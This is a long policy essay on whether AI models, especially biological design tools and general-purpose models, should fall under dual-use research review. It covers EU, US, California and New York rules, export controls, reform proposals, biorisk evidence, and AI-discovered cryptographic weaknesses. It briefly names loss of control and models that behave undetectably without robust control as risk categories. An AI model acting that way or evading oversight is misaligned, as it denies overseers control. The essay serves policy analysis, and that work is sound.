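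President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A few months earlier, the US AI Safety Institute had used a broader category, "chem-bio AI models", for any AI model that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. This category had no size threshold and would have included MegaSyn, but the Federal Register notice describing it only asked for comments.

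### The European Union's rules for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act has similar thresholds and stronger enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment and policing, but did not delay the Commission's power to fine model developers.

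A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that also pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model meets that condition if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

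Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate its computing needs before the main training run starts, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The company can contest the classification by arguing that the model will not be among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. Biden's executive order also classified models regardless of their safeguards.

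The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply to open models too, and to foreign companies that supply models in the EU. They last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

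### How the Code of Practice treats biological risk

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers the same four risks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

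The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists ten commitments on safety and security. A company that signs the code must work out how its model could cause serious harm, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add protections and assess the model again. It must also send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. This is still largely self-review because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to show its reasoning to an authority that can fine it.

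The Code also deals fairly well with the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that part of the Code, companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. They also run quick tests at set points during development, so a bad forecast matters less than it would in a review that ended before the work began.

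The independent experts who led the drafting of this chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or use other criteria.

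### Why protein models may fall outside the Act

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. It chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 generates proteins, and Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. They point out that ESM3 fairly closely resembles some of the Commission's examples of models outside the rules, those built for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems".

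This is odd because the Act's criteria for designating a systemic-risk model mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose, so those criteria may never be applied to a specialised biological model.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) suggests two ways to close the gap without new legislation. The Commission could declare that proteins and DNA are languages, or use an exception in its guidelines for models that fail the usual test but are unusually general. The guidelines give the first option a little support because they count computer code as text, but it is hard to see how a string of amino acids lets a model communicate or reason in the sense the Commission describes. The exception is more promising, though the Commission would have to accept that many tasks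 within protein science amount to a "wide range".

Neither route would clearly cover the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version took about 10^24 operations to train, while Hopkins gives that figure for the largest. Hopkins is probably right. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. For the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below both the European threshold of 10^23 and the revoked American threshold for biological models.

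Qureshi and colleagues also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a risky model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but the Commission would not have to call a protein model general-purpose to regulate it. It is uncertain how much risk such a law would remove. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, but they relied on the model's documentation and did not test the model. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger.

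### What the research exemption covers

American dual-use policy covers research but mostly not commercial products. The AI Act does nearly the opposite, exempting models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Developer A, the university group that trains a model on viral proteins, would probably qualify for the exemption as long as the model is used only for research. The word "sole" keeps the exemption narrow. Hopkins argues that the largest ESM3 model does not qualify because the exemption does not cover models developed for commercial applications. Developer B, the company with a general-purpose model, could not claim the exemption just because some of its customers are scientists.

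The Act also leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market, according to the lawmakers' explanation in *Recital 25*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. This seems to conflict with a duty to notify the Commission before training ends. The most sensible reading is that a company has duties during training only if it intends to supply the model in the EU. However, the European Commission also counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. A company that used an unreleased model to design drugs for European customers might therefore be covered.

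### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely tracks California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

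Both laws cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Most of the duties fall on "large" developers of such models. The original New York bill would have covered companies based partly on whether they spent over $100 million on computing. The amended version uses a $500 million revenue threshold instead, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

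Large developers must publish a framework for managing serious risks, follow it, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SB 53 as enacted counts expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers don't need either state's approval to release a model. They still set their own thresholds, but they break the law if they ignore them. California also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have revised its CB-2 threshold, but it would have had to publish a justification.

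New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore ask for more detail on biological testing without new legislation.

Neither law has a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of the computing power needed to qualify, and a non-profit such as the Arc Institute is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold. A computing threshold also favours efficient developers, because a company that builds an equally capable model with less computation may have no duties.

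### Proposals in Washington

By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. H.R. 6356 would require evaluation of certain models before developers deploy them, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. S. 3952 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and evaluation tools, and also covers guarding against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical and biological threats. S. 4069 concerns preparing biological datasets for AI training, while Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict the most dangerous of these datasets. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

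President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review in which companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. But the order covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology and poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also went beyond voluntary measures when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

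Anthropic proposed a more demanding framework in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would require developers of frontier models to test for and reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings, and answer to a government agency. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. A second part concerns how society can prepare for threats that AI may accelerate, particularly biological and cyber threats. The proposal would require Anthropic's competitors to do some of what Anthropic already does voluntarily, which is a reason to read the details carefully but not to reject it. Developers would still do the testing, so much of the framework's effect would depend on whether the agency had the staff and authority to challenge their results.

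### "Dual-use" in export control

Export-control officials use "dual-use" for items with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics. Most general-purpose models fit that description, since both armies and banks can use them to write software. But an exporter normally needs a licence only if the item is on a control list, or if the destination or intended use is restricted.

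The EU's control list includes some biotechnology but not the weights or software of biological AI models, according to Qureshi and colleagues, who suggest adding them. The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

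American export regulations can still apply to what a developer does with an unlisted model. Americans may not knowingly support the development of biological weapons abroad without a licence, and support can include technical assistance. The regulations generally do not apply to published software and technology, so a developer might need a licence to send a model privately to a suspicious customer but not to post it online. In dual-use research review, the public release would be the bigger concern.

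Work can be dual-use under export rules without being dual-use research of concern. Export officials look at who will receive an item and how they will use it, while research reviewers look at whether a project's results are too dangerous to produce or share. For example, a company may need a licence to export a navigation sensor even though the research behind it could never start an epidemic. Research that makes bird flu spread more easily is of concern even if nothing leaves the laboratory.

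### Developers B and C under these laws

Developer C is Developer B after it pays a laboratory to test its model's designs. The table assumes that the model exceeds the computing thresholds and that the company has over $500 million in revenue.

| Law | Developer B | Developer C | When the duties begin | What it requires that research review would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** (revoked) | Covered | Covered in the same way | When the company plans to train the model | Reports on training plans, security and red-team tests |
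| **EU AI Act** | Covered if it supplies the model in the EU | Covered in the same way, but the laboratory is not | Before or during training | Testing, incident reports and protection from theft for the model's whole life |
| **SB 53** | Covered | Covered in the same way | Mostly by the time of release | A public risk framework that the company must follow |
| **RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered in the same way | Mostly by the time of release | Similar disclosures, under a state regulator that can add rules |
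| **Export controls** | Only for restricted exports or assistance | The same, and also for shipping listed pathogens or toxins | Before the export or assistance | A licence for a particular recipient or use |

Paying a laboratory hardly changes the company's position under the laws on models, though it may give the company better evidence. If the laboratory finds that the model's designs work, a company following the EU's Code would have to consider that when it next assesses the risk. If Developer C used a separate, much smaller model to design its proteins, that model could fall below every computing threshold in the table, however well its designs worked.

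## Proposals to put AI developers under dual-use research review

Dual-use review depends on what a project might produce, so in principle it could cover a small protein model that falls below the computing thresholds in AI laws. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University want Congress to extend American dual-use policy to computational research and private companies. Two ethicists at a French research centre propose rewriting the policy's categories for language models.

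### What Johns Hopkins asks of Congress

*Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short undated briefing from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists three things Congress could do: extend federal dual-use oversight to in silico research and the private sector, set up a process for deciding which sensitive biological datasets need controlled access, and have officials develop standards for evaluating what AI models can do in biology. The Center considers present risks low and wants a narrow law to stop future models from helping anyone create a pathogen that could kill huge numbers of people worldwide.

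The second request is the most direct call for reclassification, but the Center gives it a single line. In *AI and biosecurity* (August 2024), its researchers Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues gave more detail on how such oversight might work. They proposed that a federal agency should be able to send certain biological models for independent evaluation before release and impose safety measures if necessary. A model would qualify if its developers used enormous computing power, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data, or less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data on what lets a virus spread widely. The rules would apply regardless of who funded the work.

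The first criterion would have caught very few models, since even the largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of that computing power. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, shows why computing power is a poor guide to risk in biology. Training AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, took roughly 600 times as much computation as training RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, even though designing proteins is arguably the more worrying ability. The 2024 proposal would therefore depend almost entirely on its criterion about sensitive data.

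That paper was mainly about biological models, but its co-author Anita Cicero told TIME that she also had in mind pre-release reviews of highly capable language models. In April 2024 the Center and three other organisations had already called for mandatory testing of highly capable models for pandemic-level risks, in a letter to a congressional commission on biotechnology. The letter, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), also called for the government to review potentially harmful algorithms before publication.

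The Center seems to have written its briefing before the July 2026 policy, and its request would now have a different effect. Extending the 2024 policy to computational work would have meant reviewing projects and asking for plans to reduce their risks. If Congress simply applied the current ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research to computational work, the ban could end funding for models that predict how a virus will escape immunity, which vaccine designers need. To cover companies, Congress would have to create a separate duty with its own penalties.

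People at the Center have since moved towards borrowing ideas from dual-use policy without extending the policy itself. Jassi Pannu, a senior scholar there, testified to a House subcommittee in December 2025. In that testimony, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, define which abilities of biological models are of concern. CAISI would revise this list at least every six months. It would also develop tests to run before a model is built and before it is released.

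Rivera preferred to change the dual-use policy. Under this proposal, the White House would add a narrow definition of in silico pathogen research. Federally funded projects that met the definition would need institutional review before the award, a plan for reducing risks, and tests before deployment. The Commerce Department could require reports and testing from private developers. The White House did not adopt this proposal in July 2026.

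### Seven categories rewritten for language models

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) start from a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) that refers simply to "research", and argue that nothing in it excludes information technology. US policies define DURC as life-science research, so the argument fits their purpose better than their wording. Grinbaum and Adomaitis then write an AI counterpart to each of the seven categories of laboratory experiments that the US government's biosecurity advisory board used in 2007.

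| Laboratory research that... | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models can start or strengthen malicious activity, such as disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Models improve faster than countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks, and can put subtle errors into code, legal texts or medical statements |
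| makes an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, without robust means of control |
| makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious activity and produce harmful text faster than people can keep track of it |
| changes which hosts an agent infects | Models are cheap to copy and use, which widens the range of people who can misuse them |
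| makes a population more susceptible | People and professions come to depend on AI-generated content, so abuse does more damage |
| creates a new agent or re-creates an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new harms, or apply known harms in new ways |

Some of these parallels are closer than others. A virologist can test whether a change lets a virus infect a new host, but a language model meets the fifth category if it is cheap and the sixth if it is popular. The new categories also include no test of severity, although a convincing phishing email does far less harm than an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest earlier in their paper that a dual-use technology should have a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, and their categories would be more useful if they included that condition.

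They recommend standard tests for deliberate misuse, independent human testers who look for unintended harm, and publication of the results alongside the model. They also want developers to check their training data and add hidden watermarks so readers can tell whether a machine wrote a text. They say controls should be proportionate to the risk, because too much filtering makes a model's language bland, and they call for agreed criteria for dividing responsibility among developers, users and everyone in between. Leading developers already do much of this testing, and watermarks and bland language have little to do with dual-use research.

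Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge drawbacks to dual-use review. It could stop researchers from posting models online, and less established teams might struggle to comply. Earlier dual-use guidance was too vague for working scientists, who had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Reviewers are supposed to weigh benefits against risks, but they can't estimate the benefit of a language model because it has no single purpose. The usual penalties depend on government funding, which the main developers don't need, and rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another.

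They still think the label has symbolic and political value, because it would show that governments recognise how much these models affect society. They don't think it requires rigid regulation, and would accept voluntary commitments. This reclassification would place little burden on developers, but it would hardly change what they do.

### Reasons to treat model-building as dual-use research

The older definitions of DURC included research that could yield dangerous "technologies", a term that could describe a trained model. Only the narrower scope of review excluded models, so a government could have covered them by widening that scope, without changing the definition. The central definition in the July 2026 policy requires a biological agent, so officials would now have to change the definition too.

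A better argument is that computer models can increasingly produce the same knowledge as experiments that need review. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, cite tools that predict as accurately as some laboratory methods which mutations let the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Hanke and colleagues add that models can increasingly predict which hosts a virus will infect, a task that used to require animal experiments. A committee that would review a laboratory study because of what an attacker could learn from it has the same reason to review a model that gives the same answer. Developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice Pannu called "unacceptable in other domains of life-science research".

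Laboratory and computational research produce equivalent knowledge, but only laboratory research can create a more transmissible virus that might leak. Review of computational research therefore needs to address misuse and publication, but not containment.

Developers are also usually the first to find out what their models can do. Pannu told Congress that AI companies could report their biosecurity tests to CAISI but had no federal duty to do so. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) reports that AI companies consistently wanted the government to indicate which biological risks they should test for. Companies without biosecurity specialists had particular trouble deciding what to test for.

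The most obvious gap is privately funded research. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, a private company, built AlphaFold, and they expect industry to produce a growing share of the leading biological models. As a precedent for rules that don't depend on grants, they cite the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to meet ethical standards in the human trials they use to support a new drug. American rules would have had a wide reach when they wrote. Of 59 publications on biological models, 58% had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models that took the most computing power.

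### How directly someone could misuse a model

Protein designers often reply that a design on a computer is harmless. According to Rivera, several argued at a January 2025 workshop that a design tool's output becomes a hazard only when someone makes it, and that finding a design that works takes extensive testing. Many virologists hold similar views. Walsh and Gronvall interviewed 21 people in mid-2024 and analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. Almost none wanted to ban any experiment done on a computer, some because they thought the real risk came from laboratory work. Walsh and Gronvall had contacted 84 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

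But the need for a laboratory can't be enough to rule out review. Anyone who wanted to misuse the H5N1 papers would also have needed one, and a third of the board still thought one of the papers too dangerous to publish in full. Those papers differed from most AI designs in that the scientists had made the viruses and shown that they spread. Most of the phage genomes designed with the Evo models failed. None of the virologists Walsh and Gronvall asked thought computer results alone could prove that a model can design a new pathogen.

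A single untested design is seldom directly dangerous, but a user whose first design fails can ask the model for a hundred more. Rivera expects design tools to become more reliable, which would reduce the testing needed, and argues that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than after someone has made it. Safeguards at the laboratory stage also have gaps. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues objected that no country legally required suppliers to screen DNA orders. The new American screening rule still leaves out many private orders.

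Pannu also sees a problem with waiting until the laboratory stage to review AI-generated designs, because NIH's biosafety guidelines assume that a researcher has chosen each genetic change and can explain what it should do. When a model generates the design, no researcher has chosen each change, and a biosafety officer may have little information with which to assess it. Pannu wants NIH to specify when a human expert must review such designs.

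This objection applies more strongly to biological design models than to general-purpose ones. A protein model produces a sequence, but its user still has to do the laboratory work. A general-purpose model can also help plan and troubleshoot that work, so it may reduce the obstacle that the protein designers' argument relies on, though how much is still uncertain.

### Which models a review could single out

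Dual-use review is useful because it separates a few risky projects from many harmless ones. If the test were whether a model could help someone misuse biology, every leading general-purpose model and some small ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, would meet it. A committee that had to call every new model "of concern" would learn nothing from the label. Grinbaum and Adomaitis come close to accepting this result by concluding that research on language models in general can count as dual-use research of concern (DURC).

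A higher threshold would restore some selectivity. Reviewers could look only at general-purpose models that seem likely to replace rare experts, or at those much more capable than any they have reviewed before. But they would then have to test finished or partly trained models, so the process would resemble the European Union's rules much more than a university committee's review of a research plan.

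Biological models are easier to sort. Most pose no substantial risk, and the dangerous abilities of the others are often the ones their developers set out to create. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose reviewing these models before anyone builds them. Either of two facts would trigger a review:

- the developer can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity
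- the developer plans to train it on data in any of the four restricted Biosecurity Data Levels.

Reviewers would then assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the two assessments, and recommend precautions to match. At a university, the lead scientist would flag the project and a review board would help. Funders would screen grant applications for such projects, and companies would need an ethics board. The process would start out voluntary and, if it proved useful, become mandatory for models with pandemic-level risks. Hanke and colleagues think this is fairer to developers than demanding changes when a paper is ready to publish, because a team that knows the requirements early can budget for them.

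The second proposed trigger requires less judgment than the first, but the lowest restricted level is very broad. If the trigger included older public data, an ordinary protein model could need a review just because its developers used a standard database that contains viral proteins. Limiting the trigger to the upper levels would avoid this.

Reviewing biological models in advance is also practical because many of them begin as a grant application with a stated aim. General-purpose models are developed more continuously. A company trains a large model, adjusts it for months, gives it new tools and starts on the next one, while customers adapt it for their own purposes. It is hard to say where one project ends, and an approval from the first month might no longer fit the product. Review at fixed points in training would help. Hanke and colleagues don't propose pre-development review for general-purpose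 models, because those models' worrying abilities emerge without anyone intending them.

Walsh and Gronvall raise a more basic difficulty, which is that dual-use policies have generally governed how scientists apply a technology, not how it is developed or distributed. A committee reviews an experiment that uses gene-editing tools, but not the company that makes the tools. Many AI tools in biology are like laboratory equipment in that their makers built them for harmless purposes, such as improving enzymes. But a model built to predict dangerous changes in a virus is not much like a general tool, because it predicts what a covered experiment would test. Reviewing its development is therefore a fairly small step from what committees already do.

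### Who would do the reviewing

University committees have expertise in pathogens but seldom in machine learning. Adding a computer scientist would help, but hundreds of institutions would each have to find one, and one new member can't design tests for a model that writes genomes. A national testing office could do the testing once and share the results, which is part of the appeal of Pannu's plan for CAISI. Rivera suggests pairing CAISI with agencies that have more expertise in biology.

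Developers understand their models, but many have no training in biosecurity. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a long-running dispute among bioethicists over whether scientists can regulate themselves. Supporters think self-regulation works if scientists act in good faith, while critics think supporters overestimate scientists' ability to judge security risks. The MegaSyn team acted in good faith and still missed the danger for years, which supports the critics' view. A joint review, in which developers explain the model and outside specialists judge the risk, seems more promising than leaving the work to either group alone.

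Reading the existing policies more broadly would still leave out most AI companies, because the policies work through funding conditions that don't apply to them. The legislation that the Johns Hopkins Center asks for could apply to everyone. Grant conditions could work well enough without a new law for university developers, who build many of the biological models.

Britain has taken a small step in this direction. In a 2025 statement described by Hanke and colleagues, UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, listed the use of AI and other computational technologies in pathogen research as work that could be misused. It encourages researchers to seek independent advice and oversight, and its funding terms require those it funds to consider the risk of misuse. It is unclear how it applies those terms to AI projects.

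### The benefits that reviewers may overlook

In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis object to the dual-use framing. They think it makes policymakers focus on preventing the worst outcomes while losing as few benefits as possible, as though the benefits would all arrive without help. Companies have little reason to develop new antibiotics or treatments for extremely rare diseases, so Lu and Lewis want governments to pay for AI research in such areas. They also favour ambitious public projects, such as sequencing the wildlife on America's public lands to provide training data, and more courses that teach both biology and computer science.

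This is a good criticism of a government whose only policy on biological AI is dual-use review. It is a weak argument against the review itself, because a government can fund antibiotics research and still check a few risky models. Lu and Lewis accept that hard choices may be necessary, and suggest that governments could require developers to test their models against official benchmarks. Public bodies would provide the tests centrally so that each developer doesn't have to create its own. Their paper also shows how easily people exaggerate dual-use findings. They write that MegaSyn found over 40,000 molecules more toxic than most known agents, but the software only predicted their toxicity.

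Restrictions on biological models have drawbacks that a review committee might not see. Rivera recalls that when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, other researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not had access to the code, and that scientists might waste time and money rebuilding the tool. Rivera concludes that controlled access is not the right measure for current design tools, though it may suit more powerful ones later.

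These burdens fall most heavily on academic developers of biological models, who depend on open sharing. The leading companies that build general-purpose models often keep the weights private anyway for commercial reasons, so they would give up very little if a committee asked them to do so.

### How good the evidence of danger is

Even a well-designed review may be hard to justify if the danger is mostly speculative. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers that new rules could affect, but their criticisms were mostly about method, and anyone can check them.

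Four studies have examined whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The most alarming had 9 to 12 participants and did not compare the model with ordinary internet access. Two larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published too little detail to show whether it was significant. The same contractor took part in three of the four studies. None of the four tested whether a participant could make anything, so they covered only an early stage in a long chain of events.

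Peppin and colleagues also saw limits in biological design tools. Even AlphaFold's predictions had proved less useful for drug design than structures measured in a laboratory, and training data was scarce and expensive. They recommended studying the whole chain from idea to release, and paying more attention to models built for biology than to general-purpose ones.

Later findings were mixed. Hong and colleagues' trial supported the doubts about what beginners can do with language models, and Ikonomova and colleagues' experiments supported the doubts about design tools. But the working phages made those tools look less limited than they had in early 2025.

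The evidence on general-purpose models has changed more. Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments on AI that writes instructions for automated laboratories. By the end of 2025, Pannu had told Congress about a test in which leading models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots, and the models' code ran in a real laboratory. Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 also suggest that a model can partly replace specialist knowledge, at least on paper. The advice to concentrate on biological models therefore looks less safe now, especially because general-purpose models can operate specialised tools for people who could not use those tools themselves.

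Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) quoted one sceptic, the bioweapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that governments must understand what biological models can do before regulating them. This is a sensible reason to delay restrictions but a weaker reason to delay mandatory testing, because understanding the models requires testing them, and few developers of biological models have volunteered for testing. A government could require evaluations of a small group of models now and decide about restrictions when it has the results.

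### What developers owe, whatever the law requires

AI developers can have moral duties that no policy covers. Bloomfield and colleagues hold that scientists who build biological models have an ethical duty to consider future misuse. The Fink committee asked biologists to take reasonable steps against misuse, and which steps are reasonable for an AI developer depends partly on what they can foresee.

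The developers of a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity know what it will do and can easily imagine who else might want it. A company with a general-purpose model knows less about any particular use, but if it has millions of users, it can be fairly sure that a few will try to do harm. If a test is cheap and the possible harm is very large, a developer can't escape responsibility by choosing not to run it.

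Someone else still has to decide to cause the harm, and that person normally deserves most of the blame. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of a kitchen knife. Knives are used in many crimes, but it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for them. A knife can't start an epidemic, though, so its maker has less reason to worry about the rare customer with terrible intentions. What the maker knows also matters. A shopkeeper who hears a customer describe a planned stabbing should not sell the knife, and Ekins was right to refuse the people who asked for help with chemical weapons.

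Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to spread responsibility among everyone involved, from the people who select training data to the final user. They argue that researchers should not be liable for everything a system might later do, and compare this to parents' limited responsibility for their children. The comparison is awkward because children take over responsibility for their actions when they grow up, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that a chatbot can never be a moral agent. A company that hosts a model also continues to run it for each request, and can refuse to do so.

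Sharing responsibility may also lead everyone to leave the precautions to someone else. It seems better to give each participant the precautions they are best placed to take. Only the developer can choose the original training data or test the model before release. A DNA supplier can check orders, and a laboratory can decline to make a design. The developer still has a duty when the supplier has one too, because either may fail.

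A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, improve its filters and withdraw access, so its duty to prevent harm continues as long as it offers the model. A developer who posts a model's weights gives up nearly all of that power at once, so most of the duty comes before the release, when the developer can still test the model, ask for advice or wait.

Holding back a model prevents less harm if somebody else will soon release a similar one, and developers sometimes argue that this makes holding back pointless. But that prediction is often a guess, and every developer in the field could make the same guess about the others. Withholding a useful model also means losing its benefits, which may include a vaccine or a drug that patients need. A developer who takes sensible precautions and then releases a beneficial model has not done wrong merely because a criminal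 later misuses it.

On this view, the three hypothetical developers have different duties. Developer A, the university group with a model of viral proteins, can foresee the danger well but has little money. It should at least get a biosecurity specialist's advice on its plan before posting the weights. Developer B is less able to foresee how people will use its general-purpose model, but it has the staff to test the model thoroughly and can monitor its users, so it should do much more, even though American dual-use policy requires nothing of it. Once Developer C has paid a laboratory to test its designs, it knows which ones work, so it can no longer defend sharing those by saying that they are only hypotheses on a computer.

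## Cryptography, where AI made breakthroughs without a dual-use research policy

Cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank payments, private messages and software updates, has no counterpart to dual-use research policy. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found that their models could discover weaknesses in it, and no review committee had to approve the research or decide what to publish. Both companies are in much the same position as Developer B, which trains a general-purpose model outside the funding system. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to tell, though the government privately became more involved over time.

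### The HAWK result

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or program comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many schemes now in use. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its search for new standards, citing the scheme's strong performance, and encouraged further analysis of its security.

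Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, reports that one researcher working with the Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but this work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

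The result put nobody's data at risk, because HAWK was only a candidate. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the result appeared on NIST's public mailing list, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026).

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people can still use HAWK securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete. He thought the model had completed a line of attack that other researchers were already exploring. A person reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the model had combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before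 it. That makes the result a smaller advance, but it isn't very reassuring, because many other systems may have weaknesses that someone could find by the same patient work.

Anthropic ended its July report by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate effects on real systems. It thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. Within a few months, the companies were deciding what to do about weaknesses in cryptography that people use.

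### What the companies disclosed in December

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

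The companies told the US government before the public and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, describe their methods, or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They promised stronger safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

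Microsoft's Paraphrase team also warned defenders first, but it needed to reach only a fairly small group of DNA suppliers and software makers. Nearly every organisation with a computer network uses cryptography, so defenders could not finish fixing the weaknesses in secret, and somebody had to warn the public while the weaknesses still existed.

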